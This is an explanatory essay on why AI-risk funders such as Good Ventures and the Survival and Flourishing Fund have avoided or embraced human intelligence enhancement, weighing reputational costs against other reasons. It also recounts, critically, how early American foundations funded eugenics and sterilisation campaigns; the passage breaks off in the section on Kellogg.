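# Why AI-risk funders have avoided human intelligence enhancement: eugenics, reputation and the cost of caution

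## What would funders be paying for, and what is a reputational cost?

Intelligence enhancement is any deliberate means of raising people's cognitive ability above what it would otherwise be. Some of its advocates call it "human intelligence amplification", and several became interested in enhancement because they worry about advanced artificial intelligence and doubt that humans of present ability can cope with it. Donors who share that worry spend tens of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, but most of the large ones have avoided enhancement. One suggested explanation is that they fear being linked with eugenics.

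### The case for smarter humans

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, by tsvibt, a writer who works on enhancement, argues that nobody yet has the ideas needed to build an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work) or to stop others from building an unaligned one, and that getting those ideas takes more brainpower. On this view, trial and error won't work because the first bad failure would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, proposes delaying AGI, using the time to produce much cleverer people, and letting them solve alignment, and tsvibt endorses this plan. The plan needs both the delay and the enhancement, because enhancement is too slow to arrive in time otherwise, and a delay that may not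 hold for long does little good unless something changes while it lasts.

tsvibt considers the worry that smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. He grants that, as society is now, many of them would go into AI development, but answers that this is itself a hard problem that more intelligence would help solve. He adds that more capable researchers would see the danger more easily. The first answer seems weaker to me because it does not show that the help would come before the harm.

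tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. On the usual IQ scale, with 15 points per standard deviation, that is about 105 points above the mean, a level expected in roughly one person in a trillion under a normal distribution. Few other advocates need to accept so extreme a target to find the argument interesting, but it is a useful benchmark for what the technologies can do.

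### Four routes and where they stand

The genetic route has two main branches, together called reprogenetics. One is embryo selection, which means choosing which IVF embryo to implant, here by polygenic score, a number that sums the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Parents can already buy this. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a woman who paid about $10,000 to have her embryos screened by Nucleus Genomics, which predicts IQ as well as disease risks, though her aim was a healthy child.

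In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that, by its account, predicts a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) cautions that the estimate does not prove a real benefit. The gap also overstates what parents would gain, because without selection they would usually get an average embryo, not the worst one. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's whitepaper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. Doubling the number of embryos adds only about 2 points because the best of five draws from a bell curve is typically about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5.

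Even these figures are in dispute. A 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain at about 2.5 points for five embryos, half of what Nucleus now claims. The company says its score has improved since then, and it tested the score on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, with a short reasoning test as the measure of IQ. If all its claims are right, a couple choosing among ten embryos would gain half a standard deviation of IQ. The American advertising industry's watchdog found that the evidence did not show that Nucleus could identify the highest-IQ embryo, and the company said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic embryo screening.

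Germline editing, the other branch, changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change can be inherited. tsvibt favours this route because of a short calculation. Existing scores explain about 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, or roughly a third. A genome built to score ten standard deviations above average should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or some 50 points. This assumes that effects measured within the ordinary human range keep adding up far outside it, which nobody has tested. He thinks the technical bottleneck is giving a cell with such a genome the right epigenomic state, the chemical marks that govern which genes are active, so that it can develop into a healthy child, who would then take years to grow up.

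Work on embryos is far behind this. For *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), NPR visited Origin Genomics, one of at least two American start-ups working on embryo editing, and found it at an early laboratory stage. Its chief executive says she wants only to prevent inherited disease. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States, and He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first such babies in 2018, spent three years in prison. The techniques are still improving. In June 2026 a group at Columbia University led by Dieter Egli reported changing single letters of DNA in early embryos without detectable damage to the chromosomes. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) notes that the group calls clinical use premature. Correcting one mutation is also a much smaller task than altering the many variants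 that affect intelligence.

Drugs are the most familiar route and probably the least promising for this purpose. *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”* lists modafinil, methylphenidate and dexamphetamine as the three prescription drugs that people commonly take without a prescription to think better. Modafinil is a treatment for narcolepsy, and according to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* it is widely used as a "smart drug" because of alleged gains in alertness and concentration. A few studies find some cognitive improvement, with larger gains in people who are short of sleep. This suggests that the drug partly works by restoring a tired mind to its normal level, which is useful but would hardly produce people who can solve problems that nobody can solve now.

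Neurotechnology covers both stimulation from outside the skull and implants within it. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* pooled studies of healthy volunteers who had one session each, and found an effect that explained 2.5 to 4 per cent of the variance in working memory, no better than memory training. Whether stimulation adds anything to such training in healthy adults was still unclear enough in 2026 that Wang, Jiang and colleagues did a new meta-analysis, *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*.

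Implants have advanced faster, but as medical devices. About a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain–computer interface in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). In November 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said that American regulators had cleared its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Its main test is whether patients can control digital devices by thought, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant remains investigational.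 Letting a paralysed person move a cursor does great good, but it does not make anyone reason better. tsvibt guesses that an implant would need more than a million connections to do that, whereas present ones have fewer than ten thousand and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, also treats enhancement as a prospect.

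The last route is to give people better thinking tools without altering their brains. Search engines and text editors take over parts of thinking, and large language models now draft, criticise and calculate for anyone with a browser. tsvibt dismisses them in one word ("no"), and his broader complaint about thinking aids is that nobody understands the core of human thought well enough to build for it. But he is judging them against a very high target. A donor who merely wanted today's alignment researchers to work faster might judge the tools differently. Awkwardly, though, the tools improve with the same technology that the donor fears.

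A donor who backed ambitious enhancement would mostly be paying for early research. Sellers of existing products promise small gains, and the better-financed companies largely focus on illness and disability.

### The funders

Here, an AI-risk funder is a donor or grantmaker that spends substantial sums on reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The largest is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It takes advice from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Coefficient Giving began this work in 2015, when few philanthropists were interested, and one of its calls for technical research was worth $40 million. It also supports policy work and programmes that train people for the field. Much of the field's staff and money comes through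 effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct careers and donations to where they do the most good.

The smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds paid for mainly by Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype. It expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, about a tenth of it through a new round for human self-enhancement. These sums are modest compared with commercial investment, so philanthropy matters most for work that investors will not fund. Merge Labs, a brain-interface company backed by Sam Altman and OpenAI, raised $252 million in its first round, according to Infobae.

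### What "bad PR" runs together

Eugenics is the programme of improving a population's heredity by influencing who has children or which children are born. Scholars and advocates disagree about whether the word also covers voluntary choices by parents.

Because of the history of eugenics, which foundations once helped to fund, a grant for genetic enhancement can easily attract hostile attention. A reputational cost is the loss of trust, allies, influence or recruits that results from what others think of a grant. People often call this "bad PR", which obscures the fact that there are several different losses and that they fall on different people.

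Some of the harm falls on the donor personally, for example when a newspaper calls a billionaire a eugenicist and friends, employees and customers read it. Donors differ a great deal in how much they mind this, and since the reputation at stake is their own, they can largely decide for themselves whether to accept that harm.

The grant can also harm the donor's other grantees, who had no part in the decision. Suppose a foundation funds both embryo-editing research and a university group that tests AI systems. The group may lose collaborators or face questions from the university about its funding, even though its only connection to the embryo research is a shared funder. The same grant can therefore be a much greater reputational risk for a grantmaker with hundreds of grantees than for a donor with three.

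Funding enhancement could also damage AI safety's standing with policymakers, which would hurt people who never took the donor's money. This would be association spillover, the spread of a bad reputation from one actor to others that observers place in the same group. Berger and Oehlsen say it is crucial to preserve the prospect of support from both American parties for safety measures, and a funder with that aim has something definite to protect. However, their essay does not discuss enhancement, so it is not evidence that this concern has decided any grant in that area.

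The fourth cost, and the easiest to overlook, is the donor's time and attention. Someone has to answer journalists, brief the board and talk to unhappy staff, and those hours come out of other work. The foundation loses that time even if it successfully defends the grant.

Reputational costs are different from moral objections to the work itself. Ellen Wright Clayton, a professor of law and health policy whom Hurt interviewed, worries that edited embryos would pass on changes that nobody fully understands, and that only the rich would get the treatment. tsvibt, though enthusiastic, concedes that a baby cannot consent to having its genome engineered. Someone who finds these objections decisive should refuse to fund the work even if the grant would stay secret for ever and so carry almost no reputational cost. Conversely, a donor may think a project entirely admirable and still lose allies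 over it, which does not show that the project was wrong.

Donors can also decline for reasons other than ethics or reputation. They may expect powerful AI to arrive long before any enhanced child is old enough to help, or they may doubt that the science works. Jim Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, told CBS News he has such doubts about trait prediction in embryos. The absence of a grant is therefore weak evidence that a donor fears eugenics. The hard case is the donor who thinks enhancement might lower the risk from AI and sees nothing wrong with it, but stays away because of what other people would think. That choice could be prudent, or it could be a bias that does more harm than good.

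## What have AI-risk funders said and done about enhancement?

The belief that large AI-risk funders avoid enhancement for fear of bad publicity rests mostly on one decision Good Ventures made in 2024 and the arguments that followed. The foundation did not mention enhancement when it announced the decision, so outsiders have guessed at its reasons and drawn comparisons to causes it dropped. These inferences are weaker evidence than a funder's own stated reasons. Silence is very weak evidence, because funders reject most proposals without commenting publicly.

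### The Good Ventures exits

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" worth less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking. It did not end any whole programme or cut any focus area by as much as 10 per cent. The foundation had expanded quickly because it wants to give its money away faster, and it said this had overstretched its leaders, since each new cause takes effort to understand. It took responsibility for the decision and said that the staff of Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) had not made it. It also said that the cuts did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

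Good Ventures did not publish a list of the sub-causes it was exiting. It did say that, by default, it no longer planned to take up new causes in the near term, which probably matters more for enhancement than the exits do. If Good Ventures had no enhancement grants, the exits changed nothing, but this freeze would have kept enhancement out along with every other new cause. The freeze is a stated reason for not funding new causes that has no particular connection with eugenics.

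Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, passed on the news to effective altruists and added some notes. He gave research on digital minds, meaning AI systems whose welfare might matter morally, as an example of a new area that interested his staff but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. He also said that his staff would set a higher bar for grants that might draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", roughly the time and energy of its leaders. A programme officer with a promising enhancement proposal might therefore have dropped it before Moskovitz or Tuna saw it. Nobody has reported such a case, but the rule would have made one hard to detect.

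Readers tried to reconstruct the missing list. One commenter named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and "gene editing". The animal entries are solid, since Rethink Priorities, a research group that had studied shrimp and insects with Good Ventures' money, needed other donors to carry on. The gene-editing entry is much less certain. The commenter was mostly listing animal causes, and professed in a note not to know about "gene editing for humans, like for malaria". The mention of malaria suggests editing mosquitoes to protect people from disease rather than editing embryos to raise intelligence, so the entry is weak evidence that Good Ventures abandoned human enhancement.

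### What Moskovitz said

Moskovitz answered questions in the discussion at some length. The most relevant exchange began with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about grants that might harm their public reputation or were "weird" in a way that might cause them other problems.

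Moskovitz at first replied that this was basically right, adding that such grants had downsides for effective altruism as a whole, not only for the two of them. He worried, for example, that funding work on digital minds would encourage people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. This clearly shows a funder worrying about association spillover, but the comment concerned digital minds rather than enhancement, and he soon took it back.

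He withdrew it because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. He said he had welcomed the second half of Habryka's guess, about costs in general, but everyone had heard only the first half, about reputation. He called "PR risk" too narrow a frame and listed several things he had less of than money: "energy, attention, stress, political influence". The cuts were in areas where he had little conviction and expected a lot of pain.

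His political work in the United States, for example, made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in the work and put up with the anxiety. He had also thought for a long time about whether money spent on insect welfare would do more good than money spent on chickens, cows or pigs, and nobody had yet convinced him that it would. The sums were small, but such small areas kept accumulating, and each took some of his energy. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insects take over the funding.

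He also said he could not know all the grantees and could not separate himself from responsibility for them, "reputationally or otherwise". He did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. He did not think using an intermediary would help, because he expected critics to blame him anyway. He knew the policy might give up some value but still preferred it.

Lost political influence and time spent answering critics are reputational costs in the sense used here, even if Moskovitz prefers another word for them. He also acknowledged some concern with publicity. When a commenter pointed out that the previous year's bad press had mostly been about causes he was keeping, he agreed that there would be more of it and said that he came from the "less is less" school of PR. But his other reasons need not be reputational. A donor can hate having paid for something even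 if nobody will ever trace it to him, and doubts about insect welfare are doubts about its merits. By his own account, he dropped causes that he had little conviction about and expected to be a large burden, and publicity was part of that burden.

He did not include human enhancement among his examples, and neither he nor Good Ventures cited eugenics in explaining the exits. Enhancement could easily score badly on his test because the potential for pain is high, but the test also depends on whether he believes in it, and he did not say. Applying his reasons to enhancement is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one.

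### Habryka's claim and the replies to it

Habryka made the most direct statement in a 2024 online discussion, where he wrote that "any kind of intelligence enhancement work cannot get OP [Open Philanthropy] funding". This was one item in a long list of people and organisations that he believed the grantmaker would no longer support.

Habryka was well placed to pick up information, since Lightcone had received money from the grantmaker and he had talked with its staff over several years. He said that more than one of them had confirmed parts of his account. According to him, the policy was more a blacklist of associations than a withdrawal from certain causes. An organisation could lose funding for good work in one area because of what it did in another. The cases he named as ones that he knew about were Lightcone, two educational programmes called SPARC and ESPR, and some community-building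 projects in the Czech Republic, none of which was an enhancement project.

Habryka labelled his comment as speculation and said he was confident about the broad trends but more likely than usual to get things wrong. Some details did need correcting, and he added exceptions himself. A reader also objected that the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had described as unable to get funding, had received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018. Habryka answered that he meant the grantmaker's current policy, which was fair, though his wording had been easy to misread. He was also an interested party. Lightcone had lost its funding, he had worked on SFF, and he told Moskovitz he thought the combined grants of Good Ventures and its adviser were "quite bad for the world". His claim about enhancement is best treated as the inference of a well-informed critic.

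If he is right about the blacklist, it could stop projects that would never appear in a list of rejected grants. Suppose an AI safety group gets most of its money from Good Ventures, and one of its researchers wants to spend a month on the ethics of embryo editing. The group would be risking most of its funding for a small side project, so it would probably tell the researcher to drop the idea, and Good Ventures would have no application to reject. This makes the claim hard to test, because there would also be no applications if nobody had a project worth proposing.

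Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote around the end of 2024 that most guesses he had encountered about why his organisation had declined to fund something were wrong. He said it often turned down work it considered good or important because it was the wrong team for the job or had other priorities that quarter. He added that it also advised more than twenty other philanthropists and over the previous year had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He considered Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders that his organisation advised.

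Much of the argument was about politics. Habryka had claimed that the grantmaker would not pay for policy work "even slightly right of center". Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, but that the boundaries were fuzzy and far from what Habryka had described. He thought that good conservative proposals were scarce, not money, because other donors were ready to fund them. Habryka disagreed, and estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the money that the grantmaker influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team.

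The episode gives some reason to suspect that the claim about enhancement is also exaggerated, but it does not refute it. Muehlhauser did not address enhancement, and he kept his explanations general. Moskovitz, who was receiving a growing number of complaints, had openly explained that giving more detail about particular decisions gave critics more to attack. He later said he had in mind effective altruists, who argued over where every boundary lay. Because he kept quiet as a matter of policy, outsiders can't infer anything from his silence on any one subject.

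### The reopening in 2025

On 1 October 2025 Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures had become open to recommendations on digital minds. The foundation would also consider, case by case for now, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and "a couple other smaller areas", for example in futurism and large-scale strategy. Coefficient Giving did not think the changes would make a huge practical difference, because it was now working with more donors.

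Enhancement was not on the list, and might or might not fall under the smaller areas. Moskovitz had used digital minds as his example of how a grant could burden others, yet he was prepared to fund work on them the following year, so his reluctance in 2024 evidently depended on circumstances that could change. Even if the 2024 decision did cover enhancement, it is not enough to show that Good Ventures has a permanent ban on funding it.

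A day later, Coefficient Giving appealed for more donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It acknowledged that it sometimes found outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, such as some conservative policy groups. It estimated that it could typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spent on AI safety. The restrictions are only one reason for this gap, since policy groups also need money from several sources and the whole field is short of it. Still, the estimate suggests that a good opportunity can remain unfunded for a while when the largest donor steps back. Coefficient Giving did not say whether enhancement is such an opportunity.

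### The Survival and Flourishing Fund goes the other way

At least one AI-risk funder, Jaan Tallinn, has publicly invited applications for work on enhancement, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2026 the fund opened a round for what it calls human self-enhancement and empowerment, with an estimated budget of $2–4 million. It invited charities and companies to apply by 8 July for technical research on enhancement or philosophical research on how people should use it.

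The fund gave its reasons publicly, arguing that AI could replace the human species altogether unless humanity is careful. It said that the world's demand for intelligence is enormous and unlikely to fall, and that enhancing people, especially their intelligence, offers a way for humans to keep pace with AI "both economically and ecologically". This differs from the plan that tsvibt and Yudkowsky favour, in which enhanced people solve alignment during a pause. Keeping pace seems harder, because AI developers release better models every few months and an enhanced child needs two decades to grow up. The fund's argument therefore works best for enhancement methods that work quickly, or if AI development slows a great deal.

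Its opening examples of enhancement were clothing, wheels, antibiotics, paper and eyeglasses. These make the subject sound ordinary and support the reasonable point that people have always used tools to exceed their natural limits. But people choose all of these for themselves and can stop using them. Embryo selection is different, because the parents choose and the child lives with the result. The word "self-enhancement" thus describes the least controversial part of the field. The organisers have not explained why they chose it. They may have had critics in mind, or may simply have wanted a broad round.

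The Survival and Flourishing Fund anticipated the common objection that enhancement would be distributed unfairly. Its *SFF Supplemental Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment Application* required applicants to say how they were thinking about fair distribution, for instance by consulting disability advocates or setting quotas to reach particular communities.

The round could well support genetic work. One of its Recommenders, who judge applications, is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), a former AI alignment researcher. In a personal call for projects, he again favoured reprogenetics and wrote that he was not very interested in methods that promise only a small gain in brainpower. He can recommend grants but does not have the final say. The fund has also let Recommenders stay anonymous, and three of the twelve did so in the 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025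 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Anonymity gives some protection to evaluators who fear for their reputations, but not to Tallinn, who provides the money.

The enhancement round's $2–4 million is small beside the Survival and Flourishing Fund's spending on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside tally based largely on the grantees' websites, estimates that the fund gave about $34 million that year, including $29 million for AI and $2.6 million for biosecurity. All other causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting, received a little over $2 million combined. Compared with the fund's spending outside AI, the enhancement round is a serious commitment, about as large as its whole biosecurity effort. The round may also pay out more than planned. According to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page, most rounds between 2019 and 2024 paid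 out more than the fund had estimated, and none paid out less. A 2024 round on computer hardware, the nearest precedent in size among themed rounds, paid out $4.1 million against an estimate of $1–4 million.

The fund said it expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026. Until it does, we know that one major AI-risk funder will publicly support enhancement, but not whether it will fund the kinds most likely to be called eugenics. Recommendations only for reading aids and ethics seminars would be much weaker evidence of Tallinn's tolerance for controversy than a grant for embryo editing.

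The fund described its three themed rounds of 2026 as a way to support work that might not have fit in earlier rounds. Besides enhancement, the themes were climate change and animal welfare. An AI-risk funder that had not supported climate work was probably concentrating on other causes rather than avoiding scandal, and the same could be true of enhancement.

### Small donors

Some individuals have funded enhancement work without waiting for the foundations. Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes reprogenetics, raises money on Manifund, a website where donors support projects publicly. In roughly the year to January 2026, the project received 24 donations there, totaling $106,502. One donation of $75,000 made up most of the total, and half of the donations were about $200 or less.

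Only about $18,000 of this had arrived by June 2025, when the project held a conference that drew more than a hundred scientists, entrepreneurs, parents and enthusiasts. The $75,000 came about half a year later. Small donors can evidently help a public advocate keep going, but they can't replace a large funder, since a laboratory programme would use up the entire sum within months. It is also hard to learn much about reputational fear from them, because someone who gives $50 has no other grantees to protect and is unlikely to interest a newspaper.

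### Other reasons not to fund enhancement

The best-documented explanation other than reputational fear is the one Good Ventures gave, that it was short of attention and was not taking on new causes. That would be enough to explain why there has been no enhancement programme since 2024. It explains less about the years before, when the foundation was expanding quickly.

Short AI timelines are another possible reason funders have avoided enhancement. Coefficient Giving says that many experts expect AI systems to become smarter than humans within a decade. A child conceived in 2026 would be about eight in 2035, too young to do anything about AI. A donor who accepts that forecast could reject embryo selection on timing alone, however good its reputation. When a reader asked Benson-Tilsen about this, he answered that nobody should be confident that timelines are short, and that a pause in AI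 development was important in any case. He would welcome something faster than reprogenetics but did not see anything likely to work. Funders can disagree with him about timelines without hiding a fear of scandal. The timing objection does not apply to quicker methods, though, such as drugs or software.

Even enthusiasts for enhancement have doubts about its feasibility. Benson-Tilsen wrote that he did not know how to speed up brain interfaces and was sceptical that editing the genes of adult brains could have large effects. If he wants to fund enhancement but struggles to find projects outside genetics, a less committed donor may well have concluded that there was little to fund.

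Lack of expertise is a weaker explanation. Muehlhauser said his organisation had limited staff and knowledge and left some work to those better suited to it. But Coefficient Giving also funds scientific research and the development of new health technologies, so it could consult biologists more easily than most AI-risk funders. Benson-Tilsen is going ahead even though he expects to depend on other people's expertise to judge applications.

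Finally, a donor may think enhancement is a bad idea. One participant in the arguments about Good Ventures wondered whether the foundation and the people who wanted its money might have an honest ideological disagreement about enhancement, leaving aside any link with racial theories. There is no direct evidence for this, but there is no better evidence that Moskovitz approves of enhancement and avoids it only because of what others would think.

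These explanations are hard to separate by looking at grants, because genetic enhancement is both the form most closely linked with eugenics and the slowest to produce an adult who could help reduce AI risk. A donor who funds thinking tools but refuses embryo research may fear bad publicity or may expect powerful AI in the 2030s, and the list of grants would look the same. A refusal from a donor who has a biology programme and expects powerful AI much later would be more revealing, as would a large funder's reasons for turning down a specific enhancement proposal.

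## How did foundations pay for eugenics, and how have they answered for it?

Foundations have a particular reason to be uneasy about eugenics, because some of the oldest ones paid for it. In the early twentieth century, American donors financed the office that led the campaign for compulsory sterilisation in the United States. They also financed German research institutes whose leaders later served the Nazi state. The main apologies came in 2020 or later, long after the people who approved the grants had died.

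### The office at Cold Spring Harbor

The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research organisation that Andrew Carnegie founded in 1902, opened a station for the study of evolution at Cold Spring Harbor, Long Island, in June 1904. The station's director, the zoologist Charles Davenport, wanted to study heredity in humans as well as in plants and animals. In 1910 he persuaded Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, to pay for a Eugenics Record Office nearby. Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO)* puts her first gift at $10,000. She then paid for a farm of about 80 acres to house the office, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Eugenics Record Office Collection*. John D. Rockefeller and others also helped, The New York Times reported in *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors*.

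The Eugenics Record Office cost $546,832.82 in its first seven years and three months, including an endowment, according to its own accounts in the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (5)*. In January 1918 the office and its endowment passed to the Carnegie Institution. Part 2 of the *Notes* puts the endowment at $500,000, but the accounts list $300,000. The lower figure is much more plausible, because a $500,000 endowment would have left less than $50,000 for land, buildings, equipment and seven years of running costs.

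The office cost another $474,014.69 over 22 years under Carnegie, which brought the total to a little over $1 million. Carnegie, which was still apologising for its association with the office a century later, may have paid very little of that additional sum itself. The office's staff remarked, in part 6 of the DNA Learning Center's *Notes*, that the net cost to Carnegie would be very small once the income from Harriman's endowment was subtracted. At a 5 per cent return, for example, the endowment would have earned $15,000 a year towards an average annual cost of about $21,500, leaving Carnegie to pay about $6,500.

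The programme was cheap by the standards of the time. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation gave McGill University $1,282,652, largely for a neurological institute, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Building Understanding of Mental Health*. That grant was larger than the Eugenics Record Office's total cost over 29 years.

### From family trees to sterilisation

Harriman's money first paid for gathering information. The DNA Learning Center's *Eugenics Record Office, board of scientific directors and functions* lists the office's tasks, which included indexing the inborn traits of American families and training field workers to collect the data. The workers compiled pedigrees, or family trees marked with each relative's traits, and the office treated a trait that kept recurring in a family as hereditary. This was a serious mistake for something like poverty or crime, because relatives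 usually share homes and neighbourhoods as well as genes, and a pedigree alone cannot separate the effects of genes from those of surroundings.

The office's aims were practical as well as academic. The New York Times reported that those adopted by its scientific board included finding the best ways of "restricting the strains that produce the defective and delinquent classes". In 1914 a commission headed by Harry Laughlin, the office's superintendent, proposed sterilising the lowest 10 per cent of the American population to eliminate "inferior" people within two generations. Kühl (1994) writes in *The Nazi Connection* that no state seriously considered this. Even an Austrian diplomat who admired American eugenics found the proposal so radical that he was unsure whether to take it seriously.

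Laughlin's more practical contribution was a model law that state legislatures could copy. *Kallmann Syndrome*, a medical history article, lists its targets, including the "feeble-minded", the insane, epileptics, alcoholics, blind and deaf people, and the poor. Laughlin also offered the office's pedigrees as the proof that such a law would need. *At a Glance*, a study of eugenicists' diagrams, describes how he presented a short pedigree of Wallen Wallace Smith as typical of the studies that the law should require in every sterilisation case. He wanted qualified field workers to do these studies, and his office trained such workers. The law would have created a steady demand for the office's services, which should have made its donors suspicious of its advice.

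In 1927, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*. Laughlin had given a deposition supporting the state's effort to sterilise Carrie Buck. He had never met her, yet he described her family as belonging to "the shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites of the South". Five months after the ruling, the state sterilised her by force. By the 1960s, when legislatures were beginning to repeal these laws, American states had sterilised more than 60,000 people without their consent.

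Laughlin's endorsement does not account for all of these operations, although Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory attributes them all to it. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, three years before the office opened. California, which later accounted for about a third of the national total, followed in 1909, so a good part of the harm began without Harriman's help. The office had its greatest influence on later laws. According to *Kallmann Syndrome*, another 18 states passed laws after Laughlin published his proposal. Nobody can say how many of them would have done so anyway, but the office supplied the draft, the expert witness and what looked like scientific evidence.

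It had a similar role in immigration policy. Laughlin served as the eugenics expert for the House immigration committee and gave it data that scientists later condemned as faulty. In 1924 Congress passed a law severely restricting immigration. In his 1972 history *Genetics and American Society*, Ludmerer judges that genetic theories were essential to passing such laws but were only one of several important factors.

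### Rockefeller's grants in Germany

The Rockefeller Foundation first supported German eugenicists with small research grants. In the early 1920s it paid for Agnes Bluhm's work on heredity and alcoholism, and it began funding several other eugenicists after one of its officials toured Europe in December 1926. It gave larger sums to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran many of Germany's leading research institutes. According to Kühl, the foundation helped pay for the building of the society's institute for anthropology, human heredity and eugenics, which opened in Berlin in 1927. In 1928 it gave $325,000 for a new building for the society's institute of psychiatry in Munich.

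The Berlin institute's purpose was clear from its name. The Munich grant, by contrast, began as support for medicine, and the foundation's president at first turned it down because the foundation did not fund independent research institutes. Macrakis, in *The Rockefeller Foundation and German Physics under National Socialism*, shows that the foundation changed course after an adviser suggested that the institute might train American psychiatrists. But Kühl considers the institute's core to have been its department of genealogy, where Ernst Rüdin looked for the hereditary basis of mental illness and criminality. Much of the work the foundation funded was eugenics, though it may well have thought it was paying for psychiatry.

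Rüdin became one of the main designers of Nazi eugenics. He chaired the government committee behind the sterilisation law of July 1933, under which Germany sterilised between 350,000 and 400,000 people, according to *Ernst Rüdin and the State of Science* (Yudell 2015). The law drew partly on Laughlin's model. The Rockefeller Foundation had helped make Rüdin and his colleagues leading figures in respectable science before Hitler came to power. It also kept the Berlin institute open when the Depression threatened to close it, and in 1932 it agreed to pay for six more of the institute's projects. The Rockefeller money did not cause the Nazi seizure of power, and a Nazi government would probably have passed a sterilisation law without it.

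Kühl says that the Rockefeller Foundation went on supporting German eugenicists after 1933, though its own staff were worried. One officer told the head of a Berlin brain research institute that the foundation would withdraw from Germany if two Jewish women there lost their jobs. The women's salaries came from a German "study of race" that the foundation was helping to fund. Trustees became unwilling to approve new grants to institutions directly connected with the government, since people would see such grants as "at least a tacit endorsement of Nazi policies". In July 1934 the foundation's vice-president, Thomas Appleget, wrote that projects in "race purification" almost entirely dominated the Munich institute, whose building the foundation had paid for six years earlier.

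Appleget raised this as a reason to delay another payment. In 1930 the foundation had promised the Kaiser Wilhelm Society $655,000 for institutes of physics and cell physiology, and part of the work had not begun. The officers who knew Germany best wanted to wait or withdraw. The executive committee and the lawyers decided to honour the promise, and the foundation released the money in March 1935. None of it was for eugenics, so it should not be counted as a eugenics grant, but it shows how hard it was for a foundation to abandon a commitment even after its own officers had given good reasons to.

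By the late 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation was trying to distance itself from the eugenics movement while still funding the field. It gave 360,000 Danish crowns towards an institute of human genetics and eugenics in Copenhagen, which opened in 1938. According to *Race biology*, a history of the subject in Scandinavia, the foundation recommended criticising eugenics, and the institute's head, Tage Kemp, began to do so.

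### Kellogg and the Pioneer Fund

Two smaller funders existed chiefly to promote eugenics. The physician John Harvey Kellogg founded one of them, the Race Betterment Foundation, in Battle Creek, Michigan. Kühl cites a German flyer from the First World War which claimed that a foundation set up after a Battle Creek conference had provided $300,000 for eugenics meetings and exhibitions. The figure may be inflated, because the flyer was meant to convince Germans that Americans were ahead of them, and it also credited Harriman with a gift of several million dollars, many times what she really gave.

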